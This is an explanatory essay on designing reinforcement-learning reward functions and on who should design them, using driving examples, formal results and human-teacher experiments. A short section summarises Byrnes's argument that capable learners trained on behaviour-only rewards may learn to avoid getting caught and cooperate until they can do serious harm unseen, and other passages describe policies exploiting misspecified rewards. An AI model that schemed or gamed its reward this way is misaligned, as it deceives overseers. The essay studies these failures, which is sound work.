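# Turning Human Instructions into Reward Functions: Who Should Design Them

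## How an instruction becomes a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make decisions that earn it reward. Someone writes a rule, called the reward function, that assigns a numerical reward to each situation, action or outcome. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that makes the total reward as high as possible. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, to cool data centres and to adjust language models after their initial training.

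Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many researchers in the field never have to write a reward function, because they report results on established benchmarks that already include one. In a real application, someone has to write the reward function, and how they do it can decide whether the project succeeds. Who should write it depends a good deal on what the work involves.

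### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, sets out most of the vocabulary. At each moment the learner is in a *state*. For a car, this might be its position, its speed and what its sensors detect of the traffic. The learner picks an *action*, such as braking, and one time step later it receives a *reward*, which may be negative, and enters a new state. A complete run of states and actions, such as a drive from home to the station, is a *trajectory*. The rule the learner uses to pick actions is its *policy*, and learning means changing that policy.

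The algorithm tries to raise the *return*, which adds up the rewards along a trajectory:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. The return is a plain sum when γ = 1, and only the next reward counts when γ = 0. Because traffic involves chance, one policy can lead to many trajectories. The algorithm therefore works with the *expected return*, the average return over those trajectories weighted by their probability. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return.

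The discount factor, γ, changes what the learner optimizes. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox works out the effect for a car that makes ten decisions a second, a common rate in self-driving research. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds ahead for a hundredth, so arriving at a destination ten minutes away counts for practically nothing. With γ = 0.999, a reward counts for a tenth of its value when it is almost four minutes ahead. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, such as a drive, even if the algorithm discounts internally to keep learning stable.

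### "Drive me there safely and quickly"

Suppose a passenger gives a car this instruction. To turn it into a reward function, someone has to choose the objectives, find a measurable quantity for each, weight the quantities against one another, and add up the result over time. Part of what the passenger meant can be lost at each step.

The passenger named two objectives, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes of a good drive: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The passenger presumably cares about most of these and took them for granted. If the reward function has no term for comfort, however, a smooth ride and a ride full of violent braking get the same score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning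 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to define what counts as completing the task and then add only the attributes they need, because surplus terms can conflict and obscure the main objective. Someone other than the passenger will usually have to decide which attributes to leave out.

The designer next chooses what to measure. "Quickly" might mean a short journey or a high speed, and rewarding one can worsen the other. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward function used average speed. Policies that ran on small neural networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Policies that ran on larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road, which far outnumbered the stopped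 car, no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck. The larger networks produced a worse result for passengers because they were better at finding ways to increase the reward.

Other quantities are hard to measure at all. Knox and colleagues tried scoring progress as the fraction of the route covered, but found that this gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much prefer the second. Breaking the law brings fines, lost time and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a common scale. Passenger surveys depend on biased self-report.

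Then the weights. The usual form is a weighted sum, for instance:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 for coming within two metres of its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Before any discounting, a car that hits another one once and then arrives totals 0.25, which is more than the 0 for a car that never moves. This reward would be a bad translation of "safely", though it may be adequate for the simulated traffic it was meant for.

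Two driving papers report different effects from changing the exact weights. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) drew the weight on collisions at random between 0 and 1, and randomized several other weights, to produce varied traffic. With the same list of terms, some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignored them. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing the weights in its driving reward had only a minor effect on performance, while removing terms noticeably worsened it. I don't think these results conflict much.

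A weight close to zero effectively removes the term, and Sisask et al. draw their weights at random from a range that goes down to zero.

Weights are hard to choose because the quantities have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per statistical life. Most designers instead tune the weights by trial and error. If the formula is a sum, enough progress can offset a lot of bad driving. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead multiplies progress by factors for lane keeping, speed, comfort and time to collision. Most of these factors can fall as low as 0.1, so fast progress earns little reward while the driving is poor.

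The last step is adding up the rewards over time, and rewards that look sensible individually can produce a higher total for worse behavior. In Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes ends with 3, while a parked car ends with 0. Knox and colleagues ran the same comparison on nine published reward functions for driving, and seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

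### What an aligned reward function is

A reward function ranks trajectories by return and gambles by expected return. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, including gambles, in the same order as the human stakeholder, the person whose wishes the system should serve.

His example has three outcomes. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Any sane passenger would rank them the same way, so the function passes. Now add a gamble, a policy that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on 10%. Its expected return is

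0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

which is more than 0. A learner with only these two options would therefore take the gamble over staying parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the same numbers and write out the order a person would probably give:

| Outcome | Expected return | Rank by return | Person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
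| Success | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

If the chance of a crash is p, the gamble beats staying parked whenever 10(1 − p) − 50p is above zero, which means whenever p is below one in six. To match a passenger who would accept at most one crash in 10,000 drives, the score for a crash would have to be about −100,000, not −50. Asking people whether a crash is worse than staying at home will never uncover this error, because both scores rank the crash as worse. The attitude to risk depends on the size of the numbers, which few people have practice in choosing.

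Knox and colleagues discuss the standard objection to a very large crash penalty, which is that a beginner crashes constantly and so may learn never to move. They reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Some algorithms also clip rewards into a narrow band, which can erase the difference in size between a crash penalty and an arrival reward. If the band runs from −1 to 1, a crash scored at −1,000,000 is clipped to −1, while an arrival scored at 1 stays at 1.

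Alignment in this sense covers only the problem that people set the learner. Some wishes may be impossible to express as a reward function. *Reward Function Design* explains that even when the reward function is correct, what the system has learned to value can differ from it in unfamiliar situations.

### Scoring the result or the steps towards it

The *task metric* is the measure of success that people care about, such as whether the passenger arrived unhurt. The reward function is what the learner trains on. The two can be identical, but for practical reasons they often aren't. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that a reward function which matches the task metric exactly is often *sparse*. It might give 1 on success and nothing along the way, so a learner that never happens to succeed has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward function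 also scores intermediate steps, and adding such rewards to speed up learning is called *shaping*.

The gain in speed can be large. OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 on a weighted mix of signals from the game. With rewards only for wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). Researchers working on driving often combine both kinds of reward. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses one reward for reaching the goal and another for getting closer to it. The second matters most early in training.

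Sutton and Barto write in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Knox gives a simpler example, a grid of squares with a goal in one of them. If the learner gets 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, the best it can do is step forward and back forever. If it gets −1 for every move until it arrives, its return is the negative of the time taken.

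*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small hint can mislead a learner. In its constructed example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but then commits the learner to a long spell elsewhere. If the stepping stone just before the goal carries a small reward, a learner that maximises its average reward stays on the stepping stone. Many driving rewards could lead to the same mistake. Distance from the centre of the lane is among the most common reward terms in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), but keeping to the centre is a means, and it is the wrong thing to do when a pedestrian steps out.

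Still, the advice is hard to follow. Sony's racing system for the game Gran Turismo, another of Mathewson's cases, learned from dense rewards for progress around the track. At first it stayed behind fast opponents, where it could keep making progress without risking a collision. The team added a reward for overtaking, and the system went on to beat champion players. Sparse rewards can fail too. In a puzzle from Sutton and Barto, a robot gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. It earns the same reward whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it has no incentive to escape faster.

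### Who might do the translating

Several candidates could design the reward function. A *lay instructor*, such as the passenger, has no special training in the task or in reinforcement learning. A *domain expert*, such as a professional driver or a physician, knows the task but not the algorithms. A *reinforcement learning specialist* knows the algorithms but may know little about the task. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose wishes the system should serve or whom its behaviour affects, and can also be any of the other three. The newest candidate is a language model, a program trained on text, which can draft a reward function as code from a plain-language instruction.

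In practice, people often share the work. Muslimani and colleagues write that the domain expert typically expresses preferences and constraints, and the specialist designs or selects a reward function to satisfy them. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger's request for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop selects one of three reward functions written by the designers. The passenger can't change the collision penalty, which the designers set high enough in the fast-ride function to outweigh everything else.

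That arrangement mixes two questions that are better kept apart. The question of competence is who can write a reward function that matches what the people concerned want, and experiments can answer it at least in part. The question of authority is who has the right to decide what the system should aim for. Mathewson raises the question of authority when he asks what follows if the people who design rewards and the people who live with the resulting behaviour are different groups. Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among a car's stakeholders, and expect the weight each deserves to vary from place to place. Stakeholders also disagree among themselves. *Democratizing Reward Design* (2024) reports two studies with 30 participants, one on respect and one on ethical decisions by self-driving cars, in which people defined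 good behaviour in diverse ways.

A specialist can work out that tolerating one crash in 10,000 drives requires a score near −100,000 for a crash. That skill does not settle who should have the authority to choose the tolerance, and part of the risk falls on pedestrians who never gave the car an instruction.

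## What theory says a reward function can express

A specialist can set the score for a crash to match a passenger's tolerance of risk only if such a score exists. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that it does, based on the *reward hypothesis*. In Richard Sutton's version, whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true.

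### When a suitable reward function exists

Bowling and colleagues start with a person's preferences rather than numbers. These preferences are between *histories*, which are complete records of what a learner observed and did, and between gambles over histories. On Bowling and colleagues' reading, the hypothesis holds if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

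| Condition | What it requires | A passenger who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Refuses to compare a minute saved with a cyclist's fright |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Prefers the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the town route, and the town route to the motorway |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with the same third option leaves the preference unchanged | Sets a ceiling on the average crash rate |
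| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepts no chance of a crash, however small, for any saving of time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Wants to come back by a different road |

The first four conditions guarantee a *utility*, a number for each complete history whose expected value ranks gambles as the person does. That already allows a reward of sorts, since the designer can pay the learner at each step the change in utility that the step brings. But working out that payment may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition allows a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step, which is the kind that standard algorithms use. If t is a step and h is the history that follows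 it, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the formula for the return, written one step at a time, except that the discount may vary from step to step. No fixed discount factor can capture every preference that seems rational. A reward function that satisfies the formula is aligned in Knox's sense, because it ranks gambles as the person does. The theorem therefore gives the conditions under which an aligned reward function exists.

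Independence rules out a common kind of instruction, one that sets a limit on risk. A score near −100,000 for a crash suits a passenger who is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the risk is one crash in 10,000 drives. Another passenger may want the car that covers the most ground among those that crash at most once in 10,000 drives. Car A is slow and never crashes. Car B is twice as fast but crashes twice in 10,000 drives, so this passenger prefers A. If a coin toss decides each day whether the car stays parked, B's crash rate falls to one in 10,000, which is within the limit. B still covers twice as much ground as A, so the passenger now prefers B. No reward function can reproduce both preferences, because giving both cars the same chance of staying parked never changes which has the higher expected return. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of this reversal.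 The usual remedy is to give the learner the limit as a separate constraint.

A preference for steady results causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a learner first receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. If the two chance results are equally likely, always choosing the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing whichever amount did not come up the first time gives exactly 1 every time. Someone who scores each plan by its mean minus more than twice its variance prefers the steady 1. A learner that sees only the current choice can't follow that plan, because the right choice depends on the first result. The designer can fix this by adding the first result to the state.

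Completeness is the condition philosophers have disputed most in this setting. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts people can't compare or put on a common scale. A group can also break transitivity when none of its members does, so the theorem applies only after someone has decided whose ranking counts. For example, if three passengers rank three routes in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

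Psychologists have long shown that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That distinction protects the theorem but doesn't help designers much, because they learn what people want from their answers and choices, which is where the inconsistencies appear.

### A wish that no per-step reward can express

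In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues start from behaviour instead. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward for Bob, a learner who will maximise it. Alice can define her task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal. She can rank policies, fully or partially. Or she can rank trajectories of a fixed length, as in "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that the subgoal in under twenty". They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

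One of their cases needs only two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. As a transport problem, it might be a shuttle bus that runs between two towns for ever, by the coast road or the hill road. The owner wants it to go out by one road and back by the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write c₁ and h₁ for the rewards for the coast and hill roads on the way out, and c₂ and h₂ for the rewards on the way back. A round trip then earns:

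| Policy | Acceptable? | Return for one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Coast out, hill back | Yes | c₁ + γh₂ |
| Hill out, coast back | Yes | h₁ + γc₂ |
| Coast both ways | No | c₁ + γc₂ |
| Hill both ways | No | h₁ + γh₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to c₁ + h₁ + γ(c₂ + h₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Later round trips repeat the same comparison at a discount and don't change the result.

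The owner's wish is sensible, and if the state includes the road the bus took on the way out, the designer can reward taking a different road back. But someone has to notice that the wish refers to the past, and that is easier for a person who knows how the learner represents its situation. "Always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason when the learner's state is only its position on a grid.

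Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that had such a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first lists their neighbours, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then calculates how often each policy visits each state, and solves for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal value and every neighbour a lower value. To use it, Alice needs an exact model of the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without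 having one that works in both. She also has to say which policies she accepts, and a learner with four moves on a 10-by-10 grid has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Even when a correct reward function exists, it may be too sparse to learn from, so specialists often add bonuses by hand. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts how, in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of bonus avoids this problem.

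The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels against the third, and so on down the line. What remains is

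γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the first term is zero. If runs never end, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. Every policy that starts there gets the same amount added to its expected return, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, doesn't change.

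As a numerical check, suppose a learner starts three squares from a goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving. One designer adds 1 for every step closer and nothing for a step away. Another uses the formula, with Φ equal to minus the distance from the goal.

| Behaviour | Return from task reward alone | With 1 for each step closer | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
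| One step closer, one step back, for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

As in Knox's grid example, pacing earns more reward than arriving under the simple bonus. With the potential-based bonus, both behaviours collect 3.00 in bonuses, so arriving earns more because of its additional 0.81. As Bahrpeyma points out, a loop can still collect bonuses under this scheme, but it gains no advantage from them.

The condition on endings is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state where a run stops. Suppose a car's potential is the distance it has covered, and a crash ends the drive. If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at the crash, a car that crashes on the last corner keeps most of its bonus, while a parked car has none.

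Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves can't count on any other form of bonus to be safe. Bahrpeyma warns against reading this as a ban on other bonuses, because some are safe if they meet extra conditions.

The theorem lets a domain expert, such as a driving instructor, guess how promising each traffic situation is, while a specialist puts the guesses into the safe form. Bad guesses may slow the learning, but they don't change which policy is best. Good guesses are hard to make. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the value of each state under the best policy, but nobody knows that value until they have solved the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) used the learner's current estimate of that value instead and sped up training across a set of 40 Atari games. Its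 convergence proof covers only scaling factors below 1, but a factor of about 2 worked best in the games. Shaping also doesn't correct flaws in the original reward function. If that function tolerates too many crashes, the best policy under the shaped one will crash just as often.

### Goals compared with rewards

A passenger who says "the station" has stated a goal but has not specified any rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares the two formats and defines what makes a goal or a reward function correct, in preparation for an experiment with lay people. The setting is deterministic. A goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end, and the best plan is the shortest one that achieves them. A reward function assigns numbers to pairs of facts and actions, and the reward for an action is the sum of its numbers for all the facts that hold at that moment.

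The person has one target trajectory in mind. An objective, whether a goal or a reward function, is *correct* if an optimal solution can produce the target. It is *underspecified* if other optimal solutions would produce different trajectories. It is *overspecified* if only the target is optimal but a smaller objective would achieve the same result. An objective's size is the number of facts in the goal or non-zero entries in the reward function. Rani and colleagues worry that overspecification will stop a system from finding creative solutions. Under their definition, however, the overspecified objective and its smaller replacement both permit only the target, so the extra detail only adds work for the person.

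Their first proposition is that rewards can express trajectories that goals can't. Suppose the passenger wants a detour along the coast. The goal "at the station" yields the shortest route, and if no fact records that the car has passed the sea, no other goal will produce the detour either. According to the proposition, a suitable reward function still exists for any possible trajectory that never visits the same state twice. The proof sets every reward to zero, so all policies have a return of zero and all are optimal, including the one that takes the coast road.

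The proof is valid but shows very little. The same function is equally "correct" for driving into the sea, and by the paper's own definition it is underspecified in any setting where the car can do more than one thing. A reward function that singled out the detour would be an advantage over goals. A designer who can score every pair of state and action separately can easily build one by giving 0 to each step of the target and to stopping at its end, and −1 to everything else. Because no state repeats, the car can follow the target exactly, and any departure makes the total negative. But the paper's reward functions add up numbers attached to single facts, so this construction is sometimes impossible. For example, a state in which none of the facts holds earns zero whatever the car does. The proof doesn't establish how often rewards of this restricted kind can single out a trajectory that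 goals can't.

Their second proposition, a recipe for turning any correct goal into a correct reward function, has a similar weakness. The recipe gives a fixed reward for each goal fact that holds when the system chooses to stop. Because these rewards add up, the system is also rewarded for a half-achieved goal. Take a goal with two facts, one achievable after a single step and the other after eleven, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per fact. Stopping early is worth 0.9 and finishing is worth 2 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.63, so the system stops early. A discount factor close enough to 1 would prevent this, but the recipe doesn't require one.

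Correctness in this sense is also a much weaker standard than alignment, because it concerns only which trajectory ranks highest. A reward function can correctly rank a safe drive to the station first and still place a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked.

### Whether any known reward function is safe

These results all measure a learner by the return it achieves. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, is more concerned with what a very capable learner would come to want, and he argues that there may be no safe choice among the known kinds of reward function. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it scores what a system does and what happens as a result, but not what the system is thinking. He considers almost every reward function in the literature behaviorist.

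A designer who penalises lying can apply the penalty only when someone detects the lie, so in training it is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable learner to end up trying not to get caught, and so to cooperate until it finds a chance to do serious harm unseen. He is writing mainly about future systems that learn somewhat as brains do, but thinks the argument also applies to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

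If Byrnes is right, careful tuning won't help. In an argument that first appeared in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he imagines a "100-dimensional snake pit", a family of reward functions with 100 adjustable settings, every combination of which leads to dangerous behaviour. Neither a better method of choosing the settings nor a better designer, whether passenger, physician or specialist, could find a safe combination.

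The argument depends on the premise that all the combinations are bad, which Byrnes argues for informally but does not prove. He thinks safe reward functions may be possible. In his view, the human brain has a reward function made up of inborn drives, and people often come to care about others they will never meet. He wants researchers to work out how that happens and to look for new kinds of reward function, including some that respond to a system's thoughts.

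One reader of Byrnes's posts suggested letting many agents interact in simulation and searching for reward functions that way. Byrnes agreed that some settings need trial and error, but replied that a search can't find a good function in a space that has none. He added that behaviour in simulation may not carry over, since an AI could learn compassion for other AIs and remain indifferent to people. Another reader thought that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems, in which case the tools would arrive in time. That reader based this view on two models from early 2025 and admitted that new evidence could easily change it. A third pointed to proposed goals that would leave an AI willing to accept shutdown or monitoring, though these had been supported only by toy models. Byrnes answered that those proposals mostly describe what goals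 a system should have, whereas a reward function has to be code that runs.

Two other objections apply more to Byrnes's remedy than to his argument. A reward function that reads a system's thoughts imperfectly might fail in the same way, if the system learns to satisfy the reading rather than the intention behind it. Byrnes conceded that he is pessimistic about at least some functions of this kind. The human example is also open to doubt, because an AI with human-like drives and far greater intelligence might reach quite different values through reflection.

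For the most capable systems, then, who designs the reward function could be secondary until someone invents a better kind. The argument is much weaker for a lane-keeping controller, which can't deceive anyone, and the designer's terms and weights still determine how the car drives.

### Finding the function when there is one

Bowling and colleagues also supply a procedure that builds the reward function from a person's preferences. It is efficient for a computer, but a person has to answer its questions. A crude driving simulator with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions has 10,000 kinds of step to score. The procedure ranks each step taken once and taken twice, about 20,000 items in all, and sorting them takes more than 250,000 comparisons. It then places each item on a scale by finding the gamble between the best and worst items that the person considers equally good, halving the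 range of possible odds with each answer. To capture a risk as small as one in 10,000, the person must give 14 answers per item, or another 280,000 in total.

The theorem guarantees a result only if none of those half a million answers contradicts another. In practice a passenger might answer ten questions, and a specialist might write down a dozen weights and adjust them when the car misbehaves. The mathematics does not describe how people make such judgements, so only experiments can show how close they get to that result.

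## Experiments in which lay people reward a learner step by step

Most people can watch a program act and tell whether they like what it does. For more than twenty years, researchers have built learning programs around that ability. A person watches the program and presses a key or moves a slider to send it a positive or negative number. The person never writes a reward function, but the algorithm usually treats the numbers as if they came from one. This assumption failed in most of the experiments that tested it.

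### Teaching a simulated cook

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and the program used a standard learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.75. Participants could drag the mouse at any time to send a number between −1 and 1, and could attach the number to an object by clicking on that object first. The researchers described these numbers as feedback and told participants not to tell Sophie what to do next.

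Seventeen of the 18 participants succeeded, although they weren't all novices. They rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings varied widely.

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already rewarded more than they punished in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was getting most things wrong, so success late in training doesn't explain the imbalance. Some participants said they expected Sophie to learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped punishing because it had no visible effect, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

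Participants also used rewards to guide what Sophie did next. In reinforcement learning, a reward refers to something that has already happened, but eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards for the object Sophie had used last. As a stricter test, Thomaz and colleagues counted rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Nothing worth praising had happened to either object, so the reward could only have been a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such hints. The algorithm treated them as rewards for whatever Sophie had just done.

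People did adjust when they could see the effects of their rewards. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference. People also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they had realised that Sophie was learning from them. An ordinary learning algorithm would have gained more from the extra rewards if they had come at the start.

### Why praise can lead to endless pacing

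The surplus of praise matters because it can create the same loop as a badly designed bonus, even when the teacher also punishes steps in the wrong direction. Suppose the learner is again three steps from its goal, and the episode ends when it arrives. The teacher gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns

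1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

A learner that steps forwards and back forever earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505 from each pair of steps, and each pair counts for 0.99² as much as the one before. Its return is

0.505 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

The teacher has scored every step sensibly and still made pacing worth more than eight times as much as arriving. The result depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Stepping forwards and back forever |
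|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.38 |

With a discount factor of 0, a step forwards always beats a step back, so the learner arrives.

The teacher could also fix the problem by subtracting a full point for each step away, which would cut the return from pacing to about 0.5. A larger reward for arriving isn't an option, because the final step would have to earn more than 24.6 and the scale stops at 1. Potential-based shaping prevents such loops, but a person pressing a key isn't following its formula.

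Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the "positive circuits" problem. To look for it in people's actual rewards, they first re-examined two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught a program to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more positive reward than negative.

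Next they trained new learners on the reward models from the 19 car trainers, using different discount factors. Each model was a program fitted to predict one person's rewards. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The learners collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at climbing the hill. But the trainers had been teaching a program that counted only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also counted future rewards.

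Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Participants pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give a punishment of −1. Each taught a program with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the analysis covered 42 people, between seven and ten for each value. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The groups were small, but the difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006).

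All the trainers of the most short-sighted program gave more reward than punishment, while most trainers of programs with discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One participant, whose program had a discount factor of 0.9, complained that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop that gave a net reward, including half of the models from trainers who mostly punished.

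A program that weighs only immediate reward therefore learned better from these people. In most earlier projects that learned from human reward, researchers had already given future reward less weight than usual, though they didn't remark on it. They used discount factors of 0 or between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare with hand-written reward functions.

However, Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a short-sighted program can learn which action to take in each place but not what the actions are for, so the trainer has to micromanage. They tried removing the ending instead, with a new version of the grid in which reaching the goal sent the learner back to the start and it continued to collect rewards. In the three-step example, this makes walking to the goal worth 1 at every step forever, a return of 100, compared with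 25.4 for pacing.

The change worked on the grid. When 107 new participants trained the programs, those with discount factors below 1 did about equally well, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone then tested what the successful learners had learned. When they started the learners from ten squares off the best route, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the goal from every one. When they blocked the best route, nine of the 19 found another way, but no learner with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The participants' rewards evidently contained some information about the goal that programs with lower discount factors could not use.

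### Rewards as messages

A teacher who gives a dog a biscuit for a step in the right direction may want to give it a reason to repeat the step, or may want to tell it that the step was correct. Psychologists have usually assumed that people teach by reinforcement, choosing rewards that will produce the right behaviour in a learner that maximises them. An alternative hypothesis is that people use rewards to communicate, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. Both hypotheses make the same prediction when someone teaches a single action, but their predictions differ when the learner can go round in a loop. A teacher who is reinforcing should avoid rewarding the loop, because the learner would keep repeating it, while a teacher who is communicating has no reason to avoid this.

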